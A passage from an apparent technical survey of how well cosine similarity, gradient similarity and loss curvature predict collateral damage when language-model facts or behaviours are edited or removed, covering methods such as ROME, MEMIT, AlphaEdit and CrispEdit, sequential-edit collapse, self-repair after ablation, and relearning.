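The cosine has been a better predictor in fact editing, where researchers compare activations for individual facts instead of directions for broad concepts. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) gave a model a prompt about each fact and recorded the model's activation at the last word of the subject's name, in a middle layer important for recalling facts. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for another. Across three models and five editing methods, the cosine between the two facts' activations had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change.

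These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs that covered a wide range of effects. The results are also inconsistent. For Llama 3, correlations with the change in output run from 0.80 to 0.88 in one set and from 0.62 to 0.71 in another, though both seem to be for the same measurement. Even the lower correlations are much stronger than those for concept directions.

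Comparing activations can also identify connections that we would miss by sorting facts by topic. In GPT-J, an older open model, the activations for the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a cosine above 0.7 with those for 1,257 of the other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of closely connected facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects.

Many editing methods treat an MLP layer as a lookup table, which helps explain why the cosine works here. A key vector k represents the subject and relation, and the weight matrix W turns it into a value Wk that helps produce the answer. The simplest edit, which has the same form as ROME's, adds rkᵀ to W. If both keys have length one, this changes the edited fact's value by r and the value for another fact with key n by (k·n)r. When the keys are 60 degrees apart, the second value changes half as much as the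 first. This unintended change grows with the cosine, whereas the loss from projection grows with its square, so a small overlap between keys matters more than the same overlap between directions.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) separates the wanted effects of an edit from the unwanted ones. If an edit changes which team an athlete plays for, the model should also update facts that depend on the team, but not the athlete's nationality. On average across five methods of editing facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and lost the correct answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

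They then sorted the edits into three equal groups by the average cosine between the edited fact's key and the keys of its neighbors. They did this separately for the facts that should change and the facts that should not. Damage to the facts that should not change rose with the cosine, as the lookup-table argument predicts. Wanted changes were more common at moderate cosines than at low ones, but could become less common again at high cosines.

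Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that facts with nearly identical keys may need different answers. The athlete's new team and new league have different names, so their values must differ. If the edited layer has weights W′, the difference between two values is W′ multiplied by the difference between their keys. Two keys of length one with a cosine of 0.995 are only 0.1 apart. If their values have to be 5 apart, the layer must stretch that difference by a factor of 50. At a moderate cosine, an edit can carry over to a related fact and still allow a different answer, but at a very high cosine the two answers interfere with each other.

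This explanation fits the mathematics, but the grouping alone cannot confirm it. The researchers did not vary the keys experimentally, and they describe the patterns as correlations. Results from their editing method, which takes the keys into account, offer some further support. One part of the method discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. Removing it lowered three measures of wanted change on a Llama 3 model by about 11 points each and two measures of preservation by less than 5. Another part limits how far an edit can move a fact whose key is close to one that should be preserved. Removing that part lowered the preservation measures by 16 and 19 points and the measures of wanted change by less than 2. Each test removed a whole component, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, but the two kinds of ripple effect seem to have different causes.

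The clearest predictor of unwanted damage was how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved clustered together. Edits near dense clusters did more damage without a comparable increase in wanted changes. Checking only the angle between an edit and each neighboring fact would miss this clustering, because it depends on where the neighbors are relative to one another.

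## Gradient similarity and curvature

The angle between two facts' keys describes how a single layer will respond to an edit, but the edit's wider effect depends on how the rest of the model uses that layer's output. Two other predictors account for the whole model by estimating how its loss would change if its parameters moved very slightly. One uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, and the other uses curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes. Researchers can calculate both before they remove a behavior.

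### The slope of another task's loss

Suppose removing a behavior changes a model's parameters by Δ, and g is the gradient of the loss on some other task. If Δ is very small, that loss changes by about g·Δ. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of its arithmetic loss is (2, −1). Raising both parameters by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so arithmetic gets slightly worse. Raising the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.02 leaves the loss almost unchanged.

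Gradient ascent takes the step ηg_f, where g_f is the gradient of the forget-set loss and η is a small number that sets the step's size. The forget-set loss rises by η|g_f|², where |g_f| is the length of the gradient. If another task has the gradient g_o, its loss changes by η|g_f||g_o|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so dividing the second change by the first gives the collateral damage ratio that Su and colleagues measured:

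ρ ≈ (|g_o| ÷ |g_f|) cos θ

If the other task's gradient is two-thirds as long as the forget set's and the cosine is 0.5, ρ is about 0.33. A negative cosine means a small unlearning step would improve the other task.

The cosine is called gradient similarity. Although it comes from an angle, it is a causal predictor, because each gradient measures how the model's output responds to changes in its parameters. Like other angles, it can change when the model is reparameterized, even if the model still computes the same thing. The product g·Δ avoids this problem, as long as the step Δ is reparameterized in the same way.

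### Gradient similarity between facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used gradient similarity to study how fact edits spread. Their measure, GradSim, compares an edited fact x with another fact y:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. A high value means that similar parameter changes would make both answers more likely.

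Qin and colleagues edited facts about well-known subjects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using ROME and MEMIT. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model should also change his language to Arabic. For each related question, they sampled 50 answers and measured how much the probability of the correct new answer had risen. GradSim correlated positively with the spread of the edit, and the highest correlation was 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim explains little of the variation within each one.

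GradSim did much worse on facts that should have stayed the same. On the two groups of questions that tested this, it had no significant correlation with the change in the probability of the correct answer, so it did not predict collateral damage. Qin and colleagues take the result as confirmation that GradSim applies where knowledge is supposed to change.

Another of their findings suggests a reason. After the DiCaprio edit, the models tended to answer "Syria" even when asked about his language. The edit's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". A model can stop giving a correct answer because a wrong one becomes more likely, and comparing only the gradients of correct answers would not detect this. High similarity can also accompany unwanted spread of the edit. The models still completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen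 of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar.

Huang and colleagues later found similar results when they computed gradient similarity within the edited layer of GPT-J and compared it with the effects of five editing methods. With most methods, wanted changes were more common when the similarity was higher. The association with damage to other facts was weaker.

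### Forecasting forgotten examples

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which examples a model would start getting wrong after a developer corrected one of its mistakes. The connection between the correction and the new errors can be hard to guess. When Jin and Ren corrected Google's FLAN-T5 on a question about public relations, it began to misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

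The model's scores for possible next words explain what happened. On the weight-loss example, "duplicates" originally scored slightly higher than "not" (−2.23 to −2.30). The correction lowered the scores of both words on the public relations question, by 3.78 and 3.38, which made no difference there because neither word was a plausible answer. But part of the change carried over to the weight-loss example, where the score for "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and the score for "not" fell by only 0.26, putting "not" ahead (−2.56 to −2.63).

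Gradients predict how much of the change should carry over. If one small training step on example i changes its scores by Δz_i, the scores on example j change by approximately

Δz_j = Θ(j, i) Θ(i, i)⁻¹ Δz_i

where Θ(j, i) is a table of the inner products between the gradients of j's scores and the gradients of i's scores. If only the model's output layer is trained, these products are easy to compute from the final activations. If every layer is trained, the exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every word in the vocabulary at every position in the answer, which is far too expensive. Jin and Ren used the output-layer formula in both cases.

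The test used 3,600 examples from 36 tasks. A single correction typically made the model forget between 1% and 10% of them. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of forgotten examples that a forecast flagged with the share of flagged examples that were in fact forgotten. A perfect forecast scores 100. The "past forgetting" forecast ignores the current correction and flags the examples that earlier corrections had most often made the model forget. The trained classifier learned from the same record but also used the content of both the corrected example and the one that might be forgotten.

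| Model and layers trained | Past forgetting | Gradient formula | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all layers | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all layers | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |

In these tests, the gradient formula predicted forgetting better than past forgetting did when training changed only the output layer. The formula uses only that layer's gradients, which are all the gradients needed in that case. This shortcut worked poorly when the whole model was trained, but the tests did not measure how well the complete gradients would have done.

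The classifier predicted forgetting most consistently, but it relied heavily on data about which examples had been forgotten before. On kinds of correction it had not been trained on, it scored 50.1, compared with 46.2 for predictions based on past forgetting alone. Its score fell to 34.9 without the data on past forgetting. The geneticists similarly found that the results of earlier deletions were among their best guides to new ones.

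The forecasts also helped reduce forgetting. Correcting a series of errors in BART0 lowered its accuracy on the old examples by 9.3%. Mixing randomly chosen old examples into the training reduced this drop to 5.8%. Replacing them with the same number of old examples that the classifier predicted the model would forget reduced it to 1.6%, close to the 0.9% that Jin and Ren achieved with examples they already knew the model would forget.

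### How curvature turns a step into damage

Gradients are less informative about the average loss on text that a model has learned to predict well. Training lowers this loss until its slope is close to zero, so g·Δ is close to zero for a small step in any direction. The damage then depends on how quickly the slope increases as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Consider one direction in which the slope starts at zero and the curvature is h. After a step of length d, the slope has reached hd. The average slope along the way was half of that, so the loss has risen by ½hd × d, or ½hd². With many parameters, the formula becomes

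damage ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the curvature matrix or Hessian, records how the slope for each parameter changes when any parameter moves.

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step in the second raises it by only ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005. The parameters would have to move by 10 in the second direction to raise the loss by 0.5. A predictor based on the size of the parameter change alone would predict the same damage for both steps of 0.1.

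The full matrix is too large to compute for a modern model. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would have 64 quintillion entries. Methods that use curvature therefore have to approximate the matrix, while a geometric method can work with a layer's activations alone.

### AlphaEdit and the activations to avoid

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes the geometric approach. Like ROME, it treats an MLP layer as a lookup table of keys and values. The researchers used 100,000 Wikipedia facts to collect keys representing the knowledge they wanted to preserve, then allowed only edits that would leave the values for those keys unchanged.

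For example, suppose the key to preserve is (1, 0) and the edited fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary edit that changes the edited fact's value by r would also change the preserved value by 0.6r. AlphaEdit removes the part of the edit that lies along (1, 0), so the preserved value doesn't change. The edit can then act only through the second coordinate, 0.8, so it has to be 25% larger to change the edited fact's value by r.

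Real keys point in so many directions that hardly any direction avoids all of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats very small components of the preserved keys as zero, so its protection is approximate even for the sampled facts, and it gives no guarantee for other facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model had learned 98.9% of the new facts, but its score for preserving answers about closely related subjects had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% under MEMIT. On six broader language tests, AlphaEdit maintained the model's original performance through 3,000 edits, while other methods brought it close to zero.

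*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Several of Llama 3 8B's abilities declined after about 5,000 edits. Its MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1, and it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. GPT-J declined much less. Its success rate on the edits themselves dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out an evaluation error. It is therefore uncertain exactly when AlphaEdit's protection fails.

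They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the standard editing scores looked normal. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

### CrispEdit and the curvature of the loss

CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, restricts edits to directions in which the loss is flatter. It estimates the loss's curvature from a set of reference texts and removes the most sharply curved directions from each training step.

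The curvature formula assumes that the slope of the loss starts at zero, but developers usually stop training before a model reaches that point. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring damage as the change in loss minus the change predicted by a straight-line estimate from the model's original outputs. For next-word prediction, this equals the KL divergence between the original and edited models' output probabilities. Both the divergence and its slope are zero when the model has not changed, so the curvature formula applies. However, this measure counts any change in the output as damage, even an improvement.

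To keep the calculation manageable, CrispEdit treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by multiplying the strength of the layer's input in some direction by the sensitivity of the model's predictions to one part of the layer's output. Suppose two edits respond to an input of strength 10. The first alters a part of the output with sensitivity 10, and the second alters a part with sensitivity 0.001. Their curvatures are 100 and 0.01, as in the earlier example. AlphaEdit uses only the input strength, so it would treat the two edits as equally dangerous.

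Ikram and colleagues prove a general version of this point for edits to a single layer. If an edit leaves the layer's output unchanged on every reference text, all later layers receive the same inputs as before. The model's predictions on those texts then stay the same, and the curvature along that edit is zero. So any edit that satisfies the activation constraint exactly also counts as harmless when harm is measured by curvature.

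An edit can violate the activation constraint without affecting any prediction, if it changes only a part of a layer's output that later layers don't use. Using the constraint to predict damage would give a false alarm in that case.

This is an advantage for the causal predictor, but the proof covers only directions with exactly zero overlap or zero curvature. In practice both methods allow small nonzero values, so some edits that AlphaEdit allows might fail CrispEdit's test. The activation constraint has its own advantage, because when it holds exactly, it protects the reference texts from edits of any size, while curvature describes only small changes.

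### What the editing results say about curvature

In the most direct comparison, Ikram and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained it on pictures of clothing, using different constraints to preserve its ability to recognize digits. The constraint based on exact curvature gave the best combination of old and new accuracy, and the approximations that CrispEdit relies on came close. A constraint based on activations did worse. These runs differed mainly in the constraint, so the result is good evidence that curvature identified harmful directions more accurately than activations did in this network.

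The researchers then made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ZsRE, a set of factual questions. They had another language model grade the edited model's written answers and tested five broader abilities: academic knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval), avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and math word problems (GSM8K). All scores are percentages.

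| Method | Edits learned | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

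CrispEdit learned the most edits, and its average across the five tests fell by only 0.4 points. With edits from two other collections, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, the average fell by 0.8 and 0.1 points. The claim that CrispEdit keeps average degradation below 1% is based on these results. In each case, science scores fell by three or four points while math scores rose slightly. The researchers used 200 questions per task, so a three-point drop in science is only six questions.

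AlphaEdit did much more damage here than Fang and colleagues found after the same number of edits. The two teams used different settings and tests. Ikram and colleagues say AlphaEdit could learn the edits only with a looser constraint, which weakened its protection, so the comparison is partly between two ways of tuning AlphaEdit.

CrispEdit's success at avoiding damage is also only indirect evidence that curvature predicts damage. Fine-tuning one carefully chosen layer preserved the five abilities about as well without measuring curvature, although it learned fewer edits. A direct test would calculate ½ΔᵀHΔ for many different removals and compare the results with the measured losses. The experiments with language models instead compared complete editing methods, which differ in several ways. They also changed facts rather than removing a broad behavior such as refusal.

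One CrispEdit experiment comes closer to testing the formula directly, by varying how much of the total curvature is blocked. With 50% blocked, the CounterFact edits lowered the math score from 73.5% to 43.5%. With 60% blocked, the score was 75.0%. Allowing edits into more sharply curved directions did much more damage, as the formula predicts. But the ZsRE edits left the math score at 77.5% with 50% blocked. This difference between the two sets of edits is consistent with the formula, because damage depends on the step as well as the curvature.

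### Which abilities the reference text covers

A curvature estimate describes the loss only on the reference texts. CrispEdit estimated curvature from Wikipedia text, yet it still protected instruction-following and math on the Llama model. It also needed little text. In tests with ZsRE, the math score was 50.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.5% after CrispEdit with 10 samples, and 74.0% with 50 samples.

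Part of the explanation may be that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to write fluently, which all the tests required. When asked about the status of a rare bird, the fine-tuned model repeated "endangered species" over and over. Wikipedia text would show which directions disrupt fluent writing, and protecting those directions would help with almost any task, but it would not necessarily protect a more specialized ability.

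The results were much worse for a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit, its average across the five tests fell from 54.2% to 47.5%. Its math score barely changed, but instruction-following dropped from 48.3% to 32.8% and science questions from 52.0% to 42.0%. Fine-tuning one layer lowered the average only to 50.8%, and the model learned nearly as many edits. CrispEdit's losses might come from gaps in the reference text, from the approximations or from steps too large for the formula. Ikram and colleagues varied the amount of Wikipedia text on the Llama model but did not compare it with other kinds of text, so their results can't separate these causes.

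The pruning experiment by Merullo and colleagues gives a clearer example of an ability that average curvature can miss. Deleting the components with the least curvature on general text damaged arithmetic much more than logical reasoning. Math may have held up better under CrispEdit because its edits are much smaller changes than deleting whole components. Even so, a direction can be nearly flat for general text and steep for arithmetic, because arithmetic contributes so little to the average. To predict damage to arithmetic, a developer would need to measure curvature on arithmetic problems.

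## Why small-change predictions fail for large removals

Gradients and curvature describe how a model responds to small changes in its parameters. Removing a behavior may take a much larger change, and a prediction that works for small changes can then fail in three ways. The change may take the model outside the range in which researchers checked the prediction, many small changes may add up to a large one, or other parts of the model may compensate for the missing part.

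### Leaving the range where the prediction was checked

Suppose a model favors the correct answer by a margin of 0.7, and each unit of movement in its parameters lowers that margin by 0.5. A straight-line forecast puts the margin at zero after 1.4 units. But if the slope doubles after the first 0.5 units, the margin reaches zero after only 0.95. Measurements taken within those first 0.5 units would fit the straight line perfectly and would not reveal the later change in slope.

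Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far such forecasts can be trusted. They trained models on new facts and tracked 64 facts the models already knew. A fact's margin was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three alternatives, and they counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero. They trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, usually for 40 steps.

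They ran the training once as a reference, then repeated it with tiny nudges to the parameters in eight directions and recorded how each margin changed. They used these measurements to build a response model, which predicts the effect of any combination of nudges. Its predictions for new combinations had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes, across six language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At higher learning rates (larger training steps), the lowest correlation was 0.939.

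Su and Zhang based five forecasts about forgetting on this response model, and all five failed. They had preregistered each one, writing down the forecast and the standard for success before running the test.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Each fact's probability of being forgotten, with an average error of at most 0.05 | The average error was 0.060 |
| Changing the direction of added noise changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | The rate changed by 0.032 |
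| Facts whose responses drift more have larger prediction errors | The rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| Models with the same margins have the same future | Their futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
| Two directions in parameter space predict how training runs diverge | They predicted the size of the divergence but not its direction |

The first forecast missed narrowly, and its errors were all false alarms. The third had almost no predictive value on new facts.

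In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers checked the response model for parameter changes of up to 0.08. Dividing the typical margin (0.71) by the typical response (0.50) gives a rough estimate of the change needed to forget a fact, about 1.4, or roughly 18 times the largest change checked. The estimate is rough because it is itself a straight-line extrapolation. But random variation in training alone moved the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run left the checked range whether or not the model forgot anything.

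Su and Zhang prove that two systems can respond identically to every change inside the checked range and still have very different probabilities of forgetting outside it. More precise measurements inside that range would therefore not solve the problem.

### Bounding the risk of forgetting

Su and Zhang then took a more modest approach and calculated an upper bound on the probability that the random order of training examples would bring a fact's margin close to zero. A different order can raise or lower the margin.

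The bound depends on how far the fact's margin can safely fall. This distance, a, is the lowest margin the fact reached during the reference run, minus a small buffer of 0.01. The response model estimates how strongly the random order shifts the margin, and a cap on the size of each training step limits any single shift. Freedman's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits the chance that the shifts add up to a.

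This calculation does not account for drift in how the margin responds to a push during training. A push at step 10 may have one effect by step 20 and another by step 40. The second quantity, R, is the most that this drift could add to the fall in the margin. The complete bound subtracts R from a. If a is 0.5 and R is 0.2, the fact has 0.3 of room left. If R is 0.6, it has none, and the bound gives no guarantee.

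The researchers compared the complete bound with a simplified one that ignores R. They counted a fact as certified under a bound if that bound put the fact's probability of being forgotten below 5%. They tested both bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, type of facts, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 new training runs per condition. They considered only facts that had survived the reference run. They counted a violation when the model forgot a certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed.

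| | Simplified bound | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|
| Facts certified | 81.0% | 23.8% |
| Conditions with a violation | 14 of 112 | 0 of 112 |
| Times a certified fact was forgotten | 344 in 118,928 | 0 in 34,256 |

The simplified bound failed for 34 facts, and in every case R was at least as large as a. The margins of these facts varied across runs by a median of 14.6 times as much as the response model predicted, compared with 1.6 times for facts with R below a. The response model therefore failed for these facts, as a large R had indicated it might, and the drift term alone cannot explain the error.

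Treating R above a as a warning also gave many false alarms, since most facts with R above a survived every run. Much of the complete bound's success came from excluding these facts. If Su and Zhang had certified facts using only the test that R is below a, they would have covered 31.0% of the facts, and the model forgot none of those in 44,976 chances.

The researchers noticed this pattern partway through the project, so they tested it on 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, each with R above a, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from results they had already seen.

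The mathematical guarantee covers the response model, and the evidence that it carries over to real language models comes only from the experiments. Each experiment was a weak test, because forgetting a fact with a 5% bound counted as a violation only if it happened in at least 8 of 32 runs. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps, so the results may not apply to training with Adam.

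The biggest limitation for someone planning a removal is that the value a comes from a complete run of the same training. The bound therefore predicts how much the outcome will vary around a known result, not what an untried removal will do. It also saves little effort, because the measurements take as much work as a median of 38 training runs, while 59 runs in which a fact is never forgotten would certify that fact directly at the same 5% level.

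### How small edits add up

Forecasts can also fail when every individual change is small. Under the curvature formula, damage grows with the square of the distance from the original parameters, so 100 equal steps in the same direction do 10,000 times as much damage as one. Adding up separate forecasts for those steps gives only 100 times as much, which underestimates the damage by a factor of 100. The sum is correct if the steps are at right angles to one another and the curvature is the same in every direction.

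The best-known early evidence of accumulating damage comes from Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited one fact after another in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the first phase, the models slowly lost earlier edits, and ROME edits also gradually lowered their scores on ordinary language tasks. In the second, the models suddenly lost most of the edits, and those edited with ROME could no longer do the tasks. The sudden loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME and after about 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J. The edited weights drifted steadily away from their original values during the first phase and jumped at the start of the second.

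ROME's sudden collapse was caused by a bug. Gupta's group had already noticed that the edit that broke a model would also break a fresh copy, so the earlier edits could not be the cause. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the problem to the published code, which used two slightly different keys for the same fact in different parts of one formula. With a single consistent key, GPT-J learned 97.9% of 5,000 successive edits, compared with 62.4% under the original code. The sudden collapse disappeared, but the slow decline remained.

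MEMIT's collapse is better evidence of accumulation. The edit that set it off did no such harm when the researchers made it first.

Recent editing methods last much longer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) explains the difference by how fast the total weight change can grow. MEMIT calculates each new edit without considering earlier ones, so in the worst case the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, which reduces the worst case to logarithmic growth. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT's limit is 10,000 times its value after one edit, while AlphaEdit's is about 10 times. These limits assume that the keys and the required corrections stay a reasonable size, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse.

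Liu and colleagues then derived an update that, after each edit, gives the same weights as making all the edits so far at once. Its worst-case weight change doesn't grow with the number of edits. When they edited facts one at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on a Llama 3 model after about 2,000 edits. With the new update, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 edits. It also kept its general abilities, scoring 70.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But it changed its answers to many prompts outside the edits' target, and its locality score was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

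Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that rescale each update using running averages from all edits so far. Three of these editors largely preserved a Llama 3 model's scores on five language tests through 30,000 edits. The researchers ran their own version, StableEdit, for up to 2 million edits but tested these general abilities only up to 30,000. Successive updates were nearly at right angles to each other, which would make damage build up slowly.

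Without the rescaling, StableEdit's success rate fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as for the unedited model, and its score on unrelated facts also returned to the unedited level. The paper calls this a collapse, but the edits had apparently just stopped having any effect. The test shows that the edits need the rescaling to work, but not that the rescaling prevents damage.

Other recent methods protect the model by limiting what an edit can change. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Protecting those directions substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only the stored vectors for selected short phrases. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its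 average score on six tasks.

The number of edits alone is a poor predictor of collapse. Ma and colleagues applied edits 100 at a time. After about 20,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate on a Llama 3 model was 86.1% for one set of facts and 6.4% for another, and on a Mistral model it was zero for both. With the rescaling methods, the same later edits worked better when the researchers had made the earlier ones first. A forecast for the next edit therefore has to start from the model's current state.

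### When other components compensate

Even an accurate measurement of what a component does may not predict what happens without it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much the layer itself added to the logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) of the highest-scoring next word. They compared this with how much the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

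Ablating a layer usually lowered the preferred word's logit by less than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 points would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

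This self-repair happens while the model processes a single prompt, without changing its weights. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The earlier explanation that models learn self-repair from dropout therefore does not hold in general.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is really repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of it comes from components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model and have much less effect once it is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when the ten attention heads that contribute most to retrieving an answer in GPT-2 XL are ablated, this weaker opposition accounts for 0.32 of the 0.97 points of repair, and larger contributions from other components account for 0.51. When 20 or more heads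 are ablated, the larger contributions account for at least twice as much as the weaker opposition.

Researchers can measure existing opposition before they remove anything, but a backup may do very little until the main component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name into an answer and eight backups for them. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone hardly distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.50 is guessing. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, raised the AUC to 0.94.

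Ablating components one at a time can therefore make both a main component and its backup look unimportant. Suppose either of two heads can supply a correct answer by itself. Ablating either one alone does no harm, so adding the two results predicts no damage from removing both, but the model would lose the answer completely. A developer who plans to ablate only one head can still rely on the single result, because the other head does compensate. The result is misleading for a broader removal, such as an unlearning run that changes weights throughout the model and may damage the backup too.

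Duplicate genes can hide damage in the same way, by performing a deleted gene's function. Deleting both genes reveals the dependence, just as ablating both heads does. Geneticists can look for likely duplicates by comparing DNA sequences, but attention heads have no comparable label. Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have many more heads.

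### Relearning after a removal

Self-repair is immediate, but a model can also recover through further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to label names of people, places and organizations. They then pruned the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names and retrained the model on the same task.

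In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score for labeling all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The model now represented place names more in its earlier layers, often in neurons that had responded to similar concepts. These neurons seem to have combined the relearned concept with their old ones.

Results for a second model, DistilGPT2, make it less certain that the method found the neurons that mattered most. Pruning the half of the neurons most associated with place names lowered the model's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The retraining data also contained place names, so the experiment shows how fast a model can relearn a concept from examples, not whether the concept would return by itself.

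Later training on unrelated tasks can also change the result of an edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in language models and then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA training on commonsense reasoning questions lowered the success rate of the edits from 93.2% to 50.5%. They suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because it stores them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without raising the loss on the new task. But after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning all the weights raised the success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%. A developer who plans to keep training a model after a removal would therefore need to forecast the removal's effects, on the target and on everything else, before and after that training.

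## Trial removals as a test of separability

Predictions based on small changes can miss a sudden collapse or a backup component that takes over. A developer who can copy the model can check more directly by removing the behavior from the copy and testing what else changed.

### Separability as a curve

To measure separability, researchers apply a removal at several strengths and plot the target behavior against another capability. If the two are separable, the target behavior nearly disappears before the other capability declines much, whereas if they are entangled, both decline together.

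A trial removal at a single strength is weak evidence of separability. Suppose a weak removal cuts lyrics recitation from 90% to 70% in two models and lowers arithmetic from 40% to 39% in both. A stronger removal cuts recitation to 5% in both models, but arithmetic falls to 37% in one and 8% in the other. The weak removal could not have predicted this difference, because its results were the same in both models.

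Real models can change just as abruptly. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from small models to make them faster. After losing one of its 16 layers, a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model kept at least 75% of its original score on every ability tested except math. After losing two layers, it could no longer call software tools correctly at all.

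The curve also depends on which other capability the researcher plots. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text by cutting a few of the 11,611 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. They compared this with fine-tuning the model to do badly on toxic text and well on ordinary text.

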